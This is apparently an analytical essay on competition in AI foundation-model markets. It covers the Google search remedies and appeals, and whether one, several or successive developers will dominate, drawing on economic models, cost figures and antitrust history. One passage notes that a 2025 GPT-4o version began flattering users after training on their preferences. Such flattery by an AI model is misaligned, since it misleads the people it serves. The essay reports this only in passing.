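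These rules also cover Google's AI products. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which explains the judgment, calls generative AI a "formidable nascent threat" to search engines. Google objected that AI products lay outside the markets in which Mehta had found a monopoly. Mehta replied that he could extend the remedy to stop the effects of the illegal conduct from spreading to an emerging market. The Justice Department wanted to cover every product that used generative AI, which would have included Gmail and Google Photos. Mehta limited the order to products, such as Gemini, whose main functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics.

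AI developers can benefit from the judgment too. A qualified competitor may use the shared data in a chatbot as well as in a search engine. The competitor must meet security standards, pose no risk to national security, and show every year that it still plans to compete in or with the search or text advertising markets. Mehta named OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo as companies that would have no trouble renewing their status.

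The parts of this remedy depend on one another. Yearly contracts provide the frequent rebidding that was missing before, but rebidding achieves little if rivals can never afford to outbid Google. The data and search results are supposed to improve rivals' quality and earnings, which would make their bids worth more. The ban on exclusivity came first. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reported in May that the remedies had taken effect on 3 February, but that Google did not yet have to share data. The committee supervising the judgment had not settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or the criteria for qualifying. According to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*, Google was still objecting that the enforcers wanted more than the court had ordered.

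### The appeals

PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* (2026) reports that Google filed its notice of appeal in January 2026 and its opening brief in May. Google argues that it won the defaults by being better and that "[c]ompetition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026).

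Google's main legal complaint is that Mehta misapplied the test of causation. During the remedies phase, Google said there was no evidence that any partner wanted a different default, or that Apple would have entered search if its contract had not been exclusive. It also pointed out that it already had 80% of queries before the period in dispute. At trial it had relied on *Rambus v. FTC* (2008), in which the D.C. Circuit rejected a case against a technology company accused of deceiving an industry standards body, because the FTC had not shown that the body would have chosen a different standard if it had known the truth. Mehta read that decision as limited to this kind of deception, and applied the more lenient test from the Microsoft case to exclusive contracts.

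Google will probably struggle to overturn the liability ruling on this ground. The full D.C. Circuit decided the Microsoft case, so a three-judge panel can't overrule it. Harm is also easier to infer than it was in that case, because Bing was an established substitute for Google, while Navigator was only a nascent threat to Windows. But Google's early dominance leaves real doubt about how much the contracts added, which is a good reason for caution about drastic remedies.

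In its cross-appeal, the Justice Department says that Mehta rejected a payment ban without first asking whether competition could recover without one. It quotes his observation that partners will tend to stay with Google "because it can pay more". The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a group that favours strong enforcement, objects that he condemned payment for defaults in his first opinion but allowed it to continue in his second. The states told the court that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

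This criticism seems right about the incentives, at least until rivals can use the shared data, but it doesn't remove the danger to Mozilla. The department answers that harm to Google's partners should matter only when a court is choosing among remedies that would each restore competition. The antitrust scholar Douglas Melamed takes a middle position in *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies* (2025). He agrees with the refusal to break up Google and thinks most of the remedy is well tailored, but finds the rules on default agreements inconsistent.

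In October 2026 the Justice Department and Google jointly asked the D.C. Circuit to give the case priority and hear argument as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Oral argument had not yet been scheduled when the department filed its final brief on 21 October. In the brief, the department warns that AI products may lose their chance to challenge Google if it can keep using its monopoly profits against them.

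### When bidding keeps a market open

In Demsetz's example, a maker of licence plates that loses this year's order can offer the same price next year. A search engine that lost the default on Safari also lost the queries it needed to improve, while Google used those queries to strengthen its next bid. Google's scale largely determined who won the exclusive contracts, so competition for them did not keep the search market open.

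The result could differ in a market where the losers can find users, data and money elsewhere. OpenAI did this to some extent, since ChatGPT grew while Google was still the default search engine on most American devices.

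## The view that one supplier of foundation models will win

In September 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the most capable models tended strongly towards natural monopoly, the condition in which one firm can supply a whole market most cheaply. They expected "a single, or a small number of" producers of these models, and intense competition among weaker ones. Because foundation models could be useful in almost any job, they thought developers might eventually compete for the entire economy. They also warned that competition for the market could push developers to release unsafe models quickly.

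Fourteen months later the market looked different. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), a revision of the same paper, counted 16 developers whose models had overtaken the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users choose between two models' answers. Developers' prices barely covered their running costs. OpenAI's newest model still ranked first, but users would prefer its answer to that of Google's second-placed model only about 55% of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place 17 months after its founding.

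The economists therefore made their forecast more conditional. In the journal version, *Concentrating intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2025) say only that economies of scale and scope "may create a tendency" towards concentration and natural monopolies in the future. In 2023 they had expected network effects to grow as people used the models more, but by 2024 they thought these effects were much weaker than on digital platforms, since one ChatGPT user gains little when another joins. They also added a new reason to expect concentration, which is that a developer with better models can use them to build the next ones faster.

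People who expected one supplier to win did not take the fierce competition of 2024 as proof that competition would last. Many markets for digital platforms began the same way, with a first mover, a rush of entrants and years of losses, until a shake-out left one or a few firms earning monopoly profits. The entrants had accepted the losses because each hoped to be the survivor. Any test of the single-winner view therefore has to examine the mechanisms that are supposed to produce the winner.

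### Costs that outgrow the market

The fixed cost of training has been rising fast. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the computing power for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023 and that such spending had roughly tripled each year. They say that simple extrapolation could lead to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade. (On those two figures a model would cost about $350 billion in 2030 and pass a trillion the year after.)

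Economies of scope add to the advantage of size. The same model can edit text, plan a holiday, find errors in code and give health advice, so its developer can spread the training cost over many industries, which a firm that serves only one of them can't do.

Data and talent also make entry more expensive. Developers are running out of good public text, and by 2024 about 79% of US news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. This favours companies that own large private collections of data, such as Google and Meta. Developers can also have models generate training data, but they then have to pay for the computing power. Researchers prefer employers with plenty of chips and good colleagues, so a newcomer must pay them extra to move.

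Rising costs limit how many developers the market can support. Suppose that developers together earn a margin of $60 billion a year after paying to run their models, and that staying at the frontier costs each developer $10 billion a year. The market can support six developers. If the cost then triples every year while the total margin only doubles, the market can support four after one year, two after two years and one after three. If the margin also triples, all six can stay. A price war would shrink the margin and force developers out sooner.

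This route to a single winner therefore requires costs to grow faster than what customers will pay, and Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear which will grow faster. It also requires most customers to want a frontier model rather than a cheaper, slightly less capable one. Korinek and Vipra see an early sign of this cost pressure in the deals of 2024. Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the startup Inflection AI, and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai.

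This route would be less plausible if developers reached the frontier on small budgets, or if industry revenue kept pace with training costs. Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* reports that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek matched or beat those of the American giants with a fraction of their resources. This is strong evidence that developers can follow the leaders cheaply, but weaker evidence about what it costs to reach a given capability first.

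### A loop from users to data to better models

Stucke and Ezrachi's *Antitrust & AI supply chains* describes a feedback loop like the one Mehta found in Google's search engine. Companies that build applications on a foundation model send it their users' requests, which give the model's developer more, and more varied, data to train on. The improved model then attracts more companies.

Whether such a loop produces a single winner depends on its strength. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, try to say how strong it must be. In their model, each developer's stock of useful data, D, grows as people use its product and shrinks as old data goes out of date:

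change in D = ηQ − μ_D D

The market starts with several equal developers, and one of them gets slightly ahead. According to the authors, it will pull further away if:

(ηQ / μ_D D) × θ(1 − 1/N) × γ(1 − α) > δ₂

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| Q | How much customers use each developer's model | – |
| η | How efficiently a developer turns use into training data | η/μ_D = 1.2 |
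| μ_D | How fast data goes out of date | (as above) |
| θ | How strongly customers favour the more capable model | 2.5 |
| N | Number of developers | 4 |
| γ | Returns to scale in building models (above 1, doubling all inputs more than doubles the output) | 1.3 |
| α | Weight of computing power in building a model, which leaves 1 − α for data | 0.35 |
| δ₂ | How much faster a model loses value as it falls behind the leader | 0.6 |

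The second and third factors describe the loop. With the baseline values, a developer whose model is 1% more capable gets about 1.9% more use, and 1% more data adds about 0.85% to the growth of its capability. Their product is about 1.58.

Zhang and Zhang conclude that the market tips once η/μ_D passes a critical level, and they set their baseline below that level. Their formula does not support this conclusion. When a developer's stock of data is steady, new data exactly replaces outdated data, so ηQ equals μ_D D. The first factor in the tipping condition is then 1, and η/μ_D drops out. This makes sense because a method that gets more data out of every request helps all four developers equally and leaves their relative positions unchanged. The two sides of the condition are then 1.58 and 0.6, so the baseline market should already be tipping.

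Another problem is that the condition treats δ₂ as the force that pulls a leader back towards the others, but elsewhere in the paper δ₂ makes lagging developers' models lose value faster, which widens the gap. In one simulation, this helps a developer with a sudden boost to its research take nearly the whole market within five years.

The threshold therefore can't be used as a number, but the two factors in the middle are still the right things to measure. The loop is weak if customers don't much mind using the second-best model, or if more user data does little to improve a model. There is reason to doubt that user data helps much. Korinek and Vipra say it is not the main source of improvement in foundation models, and they cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can favour the lagging firm if the benefit of extra data falls off quickly enough.

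xAI reached the frontier in 2024 with few users, which is evidence against the view that data from users will let one supplier win. However, xAI could train on posts from Musk's social network X, so it was not short of data from other sources.

### AI that speeds up AI research

In 2024, Korinek and Vipra added a mechanism in which a developer uses its own models to build the next ones. If its programmers and researchers have better AI tools than their rivals, they can finish the next model sooner, and that model will give them better tools again. Korinek and Vipra cited Google's announcement that AI was writing more than a quarter of its new code. In the extreme case, a model could improve itself without human help, which the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. The leading developer would then keep extending its lead until it had a large monopoly.

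The argument depends on further progress not becoming harder too quickly. Suppose the leader's tools let it do research 1.2 times as fast as its closest rival. Because the leader is further along, its next improvement is also harder. If that improvement takes 1.1 times as much work as the rival's next one, the leader advances about 9% faster and the gap widens. If it takes 1.3 times as much, the leader advances about 8% more slowly and the rival catches up.

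The leader must also keep its advantage to itself. If it sells its best model, other developers can use that model in their own research, and if its researchers change jobs or publish their methods, rivals learn those methods. The size of the compounding lead therefore depends on the gap between what the leader uses internally and what its competitors can buy or copy.

This route leads more directly to a single supplier than the others in this section, because it does not depend on customers, contracts or regulators. It would look less likely if the leader's staff relied heavily on AI for research and its lead still did not grow.

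### Control of chips, cloud and distribution

A company could also win because it owns something that every model needs. *Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, starts from a 1986 article by the economist David Teece. Teece argued that who profits from an invention depends on whether the inventor can keep the knowledge from others, and on who controls the complementary assets needed to make and sell it, such as factories, distribution networks or a trusted brand. For example, Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate synthetic insulin more than twenty years after key patents expired.

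Azoulay and colleagues doubt that AI developers can keep their knowledge secret for long. Their main evidence is the leak of Meta's Llama model. In early 2023, about a week after Meta began accepting requests from researchers to use Llama, someone posted its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, on the internet. By the end of that year, close to 30% of new language models from startups and academic groups were built on Llama or its direct descendants.

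Complementary assets are harder to copy. The paper lists computing power for training, the capacity to serve users, training data, benchmarks, feedback from users, and expertise in safety and governance. Meta planned to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth roughly $10 billion, by the end of 2024. A developer that has already built systems for safety testing may find it easier to satisfy regulators and win public trust. In that case, some safety work would strengthen its position instead of slowing it down.

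The legal scholars Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, apply a similar argument to the whole supply chain, which they divide into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. New applications appear all the time, but ChatGPT, for example, ran on the GPT-4 model, in Microsoft's cloud, on chips that Nvidia designed and Taiwan's TSMC made. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that this structure is fairly stable even though the technology changes quickly. Narechania had argued in 2022 that machine learning has the characteristics of a natural monopoly even on a narrow economic definition.

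However, concentration in one layer does not automatically spread to the next. One estimate from early 2024 put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics chips at 98%. That same year, Korinek and Vipra called competition among models fierce, and Nvidia was supplying all the leading developers. Control of an input can produce a winner only if its owner refuses to sell to rival developers or gives its own models better terms.

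Vertical integration, in which one company operates at several of these levels, creates the motive to do this. Microsoft was at that time OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was also developing competing models, so Korinek and Vipra thought it could use its position to "strangle OpenAI". Google makes its own AI chips, trains its own models and puts them into Gmail and Google Docs. (The economists grant that integration can also lower prices, because a single company adds one profit margin where two companies would each add their own.)

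But a cloud company also has a reason to serve everybody. According to the AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, the quickest way to profit from AI is through the demand it creates for cloud services, and cloud owners can afford to lose money on their own AI products in the meantime. A cloud company that turns away a rival developer loses rental income, so it will do this only if it expects to make up the loss through higher earnings from its own models. That is least likely when the rival can go to another cloud.

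Azoulay and colleagues think the best hope of avoiding an oligopoly may be a "rogue" technology giant that gives its models away to weaken its rivals, as Meta was then doing. They don't put much weight on this possibility. Google's Android is also nominally open, and few new phone operating systems have followed.

This route would look much weaker if a developer with no cloud or operating system of its own stayed at the frontier for years while several cloud companies competed for its business. OpenAI is only a partial example, because its rise depended on billions of dollars and extensive computing power from Microsoft.

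### Consolidation after a bust

A financial crash could concentrate the market even if none of these mechanisms is strong. Wheeler (2026) warned in November, in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, that a bust like past railroad busts could let dominant AI firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

American railroad construction went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896. Fortune (2026) reports that spending peaked in the early 1870s at $400 million a year, nearly 5% of GDP. After the Panic of 1873 the industry consolidated, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*.

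The AI industry has a similar division between strong and weak balance sheets. Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon have paid for much of their AI investment out of large profits from other businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic have depended on outside investors. If those investors lost confidence, a developer with an excellent model could run out of money before a richer company with a worse one, and the market would concentrate around the companies with enough money to wait.

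The comparison with railroads is imperfect because a company that bought a bankrupt railroad got track that would be useful for decades, whereas a failed AI developer's models would soon be out of date. The developer's staff, customers and data centres would probably be worth more than its models. A crash would also leave behind open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, and Princeton CITP suggests that these could support new products after funding dries up. If independent developers survived a crash by raising new funds or merging with each other, or if newcomers used cheap chips and free models to enter the market, that would count against Wheeler's prediction.

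### One supplier or a few

Few of these authors actually predict a single winner, although people often cite their work in support of one.

| Source | What it predicts for foundation models |
|---|---|
| Korinek and Vipra | Fierce competition at first, with a risk of tipping to one supplier or a few |
| Narechania and Sitaraman | An oligopoly that controls the technology beneath the applications |
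| Azoulay and colleagues | An oligopoly, perhaps with many small firms around it |
| Stucke and Ezrachi | A risk that a few large ecosystems extend their dominance to AI |
| Zhang and Zhang | One supplier, if the data loop is strong enough |
| Wheeler | Dominant firms absorb rivals if there is a bust |

Even Narechania, who is closest to the natural-monopoly argument, leaves open the possibility of more than one supplier. *Key Legal Insights from Professor Tejas Narechania*, an interview summary, describes the likely result as a natural monopoly or a natural oligopoly. The historical comparisons also point to a few suppliers rather than one: two main phone operating systems, three big cloud companies and seven railroad groups.

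Most of the mechanisms could leave more than one developer. Rising costs reduce the number of developers only until revenue covers the costs of those that remain, which may happen with three developers as easily as with one. Control of the cloud favours about as many developers as there are large cloud providers, and a crash leaves those that can fund themselves through it. Only the two self-reinforcing loops, through user data and through AI research, continue to disadvantage the second-placed firm after the others have left. There is little evidence for the data loop, so the case for a single supplier rests mostly on the AI research loop.

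An oligopoly can still involve competition for the market, since developers would compete for a limited number of places. But if there is room for three developers, the second does not need to catch the first to survive. The third and fourth would face the strongest pressure to hurry.

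## The view that several suppliers will keep competing

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that the market for foundation models can support several competing developers in the long run. They wrote mainly in reply to Narechania and Sitaraman. They say that training a model costs little compared with what customers will pay for it, that rivals can soon match a leading model for a fraction of its cost, and that user data no longer improves models much. They add that models differ enough for customers to want more than one.

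### Training costs and demand

Whether a market is a natural monopoly depends on how large the fixed cost is relative to demand, so a market can stop being one as demand grows. Goldstein and Salib give the example of a factory that makes ping-pong balls. Once it runs at full capacity, a second firm may be able to build the next factory more cheaply than the first firm could. Airlines and power plants also looked like natural monopolies but turned out not to be.

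Goldstein and Salib take their figures for AI from OpenAI. GPT-4 cost roughly $100 million to train, and some observers guessed that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion. Running ChatGPT for its more than 900 million weekly users might cost $5 billion, and OpenAI expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. They conclude that fixed costs do not keep competitors out of a market in which $1 billion of investment and $5 billion of running costs bring in over $10 billion.

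Those figures leave about $5 billion after running costs. If they described the whole market, five developers could each spend $1 billion training a model and break even. If training a model cost $5 billion, only one developer could break even.

If training costs $1 billion, one developer could serve everyone for $6 billion and two could do so for $7 billion, so the market would still meet the formal definition of a natural monopoly. The comparison shows only that customers can afford some duplicated training.

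It also leaves out research. In a footnote, Goldstein and Salib say that frontier developers lose a lot of money, probably because they invest heavily in research and growth rather than because earlier models failed to pay off. But research is a fixed cost too, and adding it to the $1 billion for training quickly changes the answer.

| Research spending per developer | Total fixed cost per developer | Developers that a $5 billion margin can support |
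|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | 5 |
| $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion | 3 |
| $1.5 billion | $2.5 billion | 2 |
| $4 billion | $5 billion | 1 |
| More than $4 billion | More than $5 billion | None without outside money |

Goldstein and Salib give no figure for research, but they write that frontier developers are spending all their profits, plus hundreds of billions of dollars from investors, on research and development, which suggests that the last row applies. A developer can cut its research budget and keep selling its current model, but not for long if its rivals keep releasing better ones. The market can therefore support several frontier developers only if demand grows enough to pay for their research, which is the race between costs and revenue that Korinek and Vipra described.

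*Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (2024), an earlier assessment by Jon Schmid, Tobias Sytsma and Anton Shenk for the research organisation RAND, did count research among the fixed costs, along with computing power and training data. It judged the market of the time by whether the products were alike, how far costs were sunk (impossible to recover on leaving the market), and whether there were network effects and economies of scale and scope. It treated the computing power needed to run models as a less significant cost, whereas in Goldstein and Salib's figures, running the model costs five times as much as training it. This change favours Goldstein and Salib's view, since high running costs shrink a single supplier's advantage.

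### How long a leader can charge more

Fast following means matching a leader's model some months later at much lower cost. Goldstein and Salib give two reasons to expect it to continue. First, training methods keep improving. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $500 million in eight months and $125 million in two years. Goldstein and Salib say that if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast in the nineteenth century, a competitor could have built a railroad a few years after the first one and competed on price.

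The other reason is that extra computing power brings smaller and smaller improvements. Suppose that each tenfold increase reduces a model's errors by 12%. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would make only about 14% more errors than the leader, even if its methods were no better.

Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek's V3, which came out in late 2024, cost just over $5 million to train, and easily outperformed GPT-4, which had cost more than $100 million. Critics object that the $5 million excludes the research that made the cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure for GPT-4 excludes research too, and that anyone can now build a model as good as V3 for about $5 million. This is a good answer for a company that needs only V3's abilities, but a company that wants to match the next frontier model needs either new research of its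 own or access to someone else's.

If competitors continue to follow the leader quickly, it can charge a monopoly price only for tasks that no cheaper model can do, and only until they catch up. Suppose customers will pay an extra $200 million a month for those tasks and competitors are six months behind. The leader would earn an extra $1.2 billion, enough to pay for a $1 billion training run but with little left for research.

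However, a model that is nearly as good can be much less useful. If one model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and another 97%, the first will complete 50 steps without a mistake about 61% of the time and the second about 22%. Customers with long tasks may pay a great deal for the better model. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of model prices since 2020, found that prices fell steadily for cheap and mid-range models but showed no such trend for the most expensive ones, because models that reason at length cost far more.

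Gertz and Kilcrease (2026), in *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, suggest that the market could split. A small group of customers, such as scientists doing advanced research, would buy frontier models, while most people and companies would use "good enough" models that offer about 80% of the performance for 10% of the price. Suppliers could then compete fiercely for most customers while a single supplier served the frontier. They also accept that one developer could take the whole market if its AI learned to improve itself.

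Followers may also become less able to copy leading models. They can train a model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation, but leading developers prohibit this in their terms of service. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have said that Chinese companies distilled their models, and in April 2026 the White House announced an initiative to stop the practice. Gertz and Kilcrease say that it is unclear how much followers depend on distillation, but that they may fall behind if the restrictions work.

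Neither of Goldstein and Salib's reasons requires distillation, so a successful ban on it would probably delay followers rather than stop them. If the delay in the example rose from six months to twelve, the leader would earn an extra $2.4 billion instead of $1.2 billion. A longer delay could also encourage further advances, because leaders have little reason to pay for new models that others can copy immediately. Goldstein and Salib think that a few months of high profits may be about the right reward.

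### Training without users' data

Goldstein and Salib say that the loop from users to data to better models weakened when developers turned to reinforcement learning. In this method, the developer builds a virtual environment with hard tasks and a way to check the answers, such as a set of mathematics problems. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. Progress then depends mainly on how good the environments are, not on how many people use the model. Too much training on users' preferences can even do harm, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o began to flatter people.

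In *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, Abbott and Marar (2025) argued that newcomers could get enough data by collecting it from the web, buying it, licensing it or generating it. But customers were still unevenly divided among suppliers. By their figures, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, which both ran on OpenAI's models, together had 73.8% of the chatbot market in January 2025.

Developers have to pay to build training environments, so using them in place of user data shifts the advantage from developers with many users to developers with plenty of money. Users may also still help by showing a developer which tasks its models fail at. Goldstein and Salib accept that user data could become important again, for example if an AI learns an electrician's job by watching through a camera and telling a person what to do. But they point out that the developer might have to pay that person, in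 which case a newcomer could pay for the same kind of lessons.

They seem right that the data loop is weaker than in search. Reinforcement learning does nothing, however, to weaken the AI research loop.

### Interchangeable models or distinct ones

Several suppliers could coexist in two different ways. In one, models become commodities, which customers treat as interchangeable and choose mainly by price. Manidis and Roberts (2026), in *The Commanding Heights*, write that new frontier models already become commodities within months, and expect the lasting wealth to go to whoever controls the things AI needs to be useful. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, goes further and says that free models have already reached the frontier and ended the advantage of training on a huge scale.

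Goldstein and Salib sketch what a commodity market might look like in 2045. After two decades of 10% annual growth, the world economy produces $672 trillion a year. Four AI companies each have $10 trillion in revenue but, like American grocery stores, keep only about 1% of it as profit. Each therefore earns $100 billion, about what Apple or Google earns today, in an economy six times as large.

In this version, developers would have trouble paying for new models. If they sell identical products, each can win customers by undercutting the others until the price falls to the cost of running the model. Goldstein and Salib describe the same problem with two ping-pong factories, neither of which would ever recover the cost of its building. In their 2045 scenario, prices cover running costs and "not much more". If the $100 billion is all that remains after those costs, it must also pay for training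 and research. Thin margins can therefore last only if new models are cheap to develop.

In the other version, the sellers offer different products. Goldstein and Salib note that some people prefer Claude's personality to ChatGPT's, and that one model may be better at code and another at mathematics, so a customer may pay for both. A developer can then charge more than its running costs without losing all its customers, and use the difference to train the next model. The University of Maryland's *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all growing, with strategies based on scale, links to other products, and premium quality.

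Some evidence suggests that customers don't choose on price alone. *State of AI* (2026) examined use on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, and found that models priced 10% lower had only 0.5–0.7% more use. Because expensive models tend to be better, this comparison does not show what would happen if one developer cut its price, but it does show that cheap models had not driven out expensive ones. Price may matter even less to ordinary users. Wang and Siler-Evans (2026), in *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, note that most people use free versions and never see the difference in price between American and Chinese models.

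In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) describes four futures, which depend on how interchangeable models become and how much money it takes to build a competitive one.

| | Little capital needed | A lot of capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable models | "Generic AI": many companies catch up, and models become cheap, like medicines whose patents have expired | "Brent Crude AI": a few very large companies sell nearly identical models |
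| Distinct models | "Specialized Frontiers": general-purpose models are alike, but some developers keep a lead in particular fields through data that others lack | "Big AI": each generation costs more than the last, and a few giants earn high profits |

Cheap training and quick imitation lead towards Generic AI, the future in which companies can most easily survive on thin margins. Specialized Frontiers comes closest to a stable group of sellers with different products. Brent Crude AI looks the least stable of the four, because high fixed costs and identical products would force some companies out until the survivors could raise their prices. Big AI would also leave several suppliers, but newcomers would find it very hard to join them. Gahntz says that only Big AI would justify investors' valuations of the frontier developers, and that suppliers of chips and computing power would do well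 in all four futures.

In 2026, the market had features of more than one of these futures. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* calls it "highly oligopolistic" because of high entry costs, but finds that the number of developers offering the best quality at some price rose from two to eight in three years.

### Investors' money

This competition could be temporary if investors are paying for it. By Goldstein and Salib's figures, ChatGPT brings in more revenue than it costs to run, so investors are paying for research and growth rather than for each answer. If the money ran out, competition to develop the next model could suffer first, while existing models could stay on sale.

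Some of the money also comes from companies that profit when developers spend it. Grogan describes how a cloud company buys a stake in a developer, which then spends the money on that company's computing services. The cloud company counts this as revenue, and the heavy spending helps justify a higher valuation when the developer next raises money. Amazon, for example, invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which uses Amazon's cloud and chips, and by February 2026 Amazon valued its stake at $60.6 billion. Gertz and Kilcrease warn that such deals can make demand look larger than it is, and that trouble at one company could quickly spread to others.

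If funding dried up, developers without other profits to draw on would have to cut their research most. They might then fall behind, whereas equal cuts could let every developer keep its place while progress slowed. Researchers at the University of Maryland also warn that the leading assistants may not keep growing together once the market expands more slowly and capital becomes scarcer. Followers that train models cheaply would need less money to survive, but they would also have fewer new frontier models to follow.

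## The view that leaders will replace one another in turn

A market can have one dominant supplier at any moment and several over a decade. VisiCalc was the first leader in spreadsheets for personal computers, followed by Lotus 1-2-3 and then Microsoft Excel. In word processing, WordPerfect displaced WordStar and led for about six years, until Microsoft Word displaced it. If foundation models follow this pattern, the developer of the best model will take most of the market, earn high profits for a while, and lose its position when someone else builds a much better one.

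Shelanski and Sidak (2001), in *Antitrust Divestiture in Network Industries*, call this succession of leaders rivalry over time, as opposed to rivalry across a market. Their main example is IBM. The US Justice Department pursued the company for thirteen years over its dominance of mainframe computers and dropped the case in 1982. By then the personal computer was taking over, and IBM became one of several strong competitors in that market. William Baxter, the official who dropped the case, said in 1997 that companies would "compete for markets, rather than in markets".

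Much of this literature came out of the Microsoft case, in which the D.C. Circuit declined to decide whether software leaders really do replace one another in turn. Some of it was written by people on Microsoft's side. Schmalensee was the company's economic expert at the trial, and Sidak had worked for it as a consultant. Their ties to Microsoft are a reason to look closely at the examples, though they don't make the argument wrong. In both spreadsheets and word processing, the succession stopped at Microsoft, which also owned Windows. Evans and Schmalensee themselves say that the move to Windows helped Word.

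### Which industries have repeated races

Evans and Schmalensee list several features that tend to produce repeated races. Foundation models have some of them.

| Feature | Effect on competition | Foundation models |
|---|---|---|
| High fixed costs and a low cost per unit | The firm with the most sales has the lowest average cost | Training and research cost a lot, but so does running the models |
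| Assets that consist mostly of ideas and skilled staff | A newcomer needs little capital, and factories don't protect the leader | Staff and ideas matter, but so do billions of dollars' worth of chips |
| Network effects | Each new customer makes the leader's product more attractive to the next one | Weak so far |
| Frequent major innovations | A much better product can overcome the leader's advantages | Frequent, though many releases are small improvements |

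High fixed costs and network effects produce a single winner in each contest for the market, while cheap entry and major innovations allow a rival to replace that winner. Because network effects among foundation models are weak, the result could instead be ordinary competition in the market, in which the technical lead changes often but no leader ever wins most of the customers.

Something like this happened with ulcer drugs. SmithKline launched Tagamet in 1977, and Glaxo's Zantac, which arrived in 1983, had overtaken it by 1988. Five years later Zantac had 55% of the market, but Tagamet still had 21% and two other drugs shared the rest. In November CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, announced a study, saying that in generative AI "market leaders keep getting overtaken". The same caution applies to that study, because leaders replace one another in the sense that matters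 here only if most of the customers move too.

Innovation races can also end. Evans and Schmalensee point out that the American car industry innovated rapidly in its early years and was then comparatively stable for several decades. In 1910 it would have been reasonable to expect new leaders to keep appearing, but by 1950 that expectation would have proved wrong.

### Why a leader may hold back

Whether a rival replaces the leader depends partly on which of them has more to gain from developing the next product. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that a monopolist that faces no threat of competition gains less from an invention than a firm in a competitive industry, because the invention replaces profits that the monopolist already earns. Economists now call this the replacement effect.

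Suppose the leading developer's current model earns $6 billion a year. A new model would make it obsolete and earn $10 billion a year for whoever built it. The leader would gain only $4 billion a year from the new model, but a challenger with no sales would gain the full $10 billion. If development costs the equivalent of $5 billion a year, the challenger has reason to build the new model, but the leader doesn't as long as it thinks nobody else will.

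The threat of a challenger weakens the effect. If the leader thinks a rival has a 50% chance of succeeding, doing nothing is worth only $3 billion a year on average, so the leader would gain $7 billion by succeeding first. It has as much to gain as the challenger only if it would otherwise be certain to lose its present profits.

*Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) describes how Jennifer Reinganum built this into a theory of succession. In her 1983 model, spending on research raises a firm's chance of making a discovery but doesn't guarantee it. If the discovery would wipe out the old product, the incumbent invests less than its challenger. In 1985 she extended the model to many firms and a series of inventions, each more valuable than the last, and found that the latest winner always invests less than each of its challengers. Leaders in such an industry therefore tend to be replaced,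 even if they are well managed.

### Why a leader may outspend its challengers

Gilbert and David Newbery had reached the opposite conclusion in 1982 for inventions that leave the old product with some value. Suppose the new model is better than the leader's current one, but some customers would still buy the old one at a lower price. If the leader gets the new model, it keeps the whole market and earns $10 billion a year. If the challenger gets it, the two firms compete, and the challenger earns $5 billion a year and the leader $2 billion.

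The challenger would then pay up to $5 billion a year for the new model. The leader would pay up to $8 billion, which is the difference between keeping its monopoly and sharing the market. With M for the monopoly profit, and E and L for what the entrant and the leader earn when they compete, the leader will outbid the entrant if:

M − L > E

This is the same as saying that one firm alone earns more than the two earn together, which is usually true because competition lowers prices. But if the new model makes the old one worthless, E equals M and L is zero, so both firms would bid the same amount and the leader would lose its advantage.

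The argument treats research as an auction for a single patent. It works only if the firm that spends the most is nearly certain to win and the patent blocks every other way into the market. Neither condition fits foundation models well. A developer can spend more than anyone else and still produce a disappointing model, and its rivals can reach the same capability by other methods.

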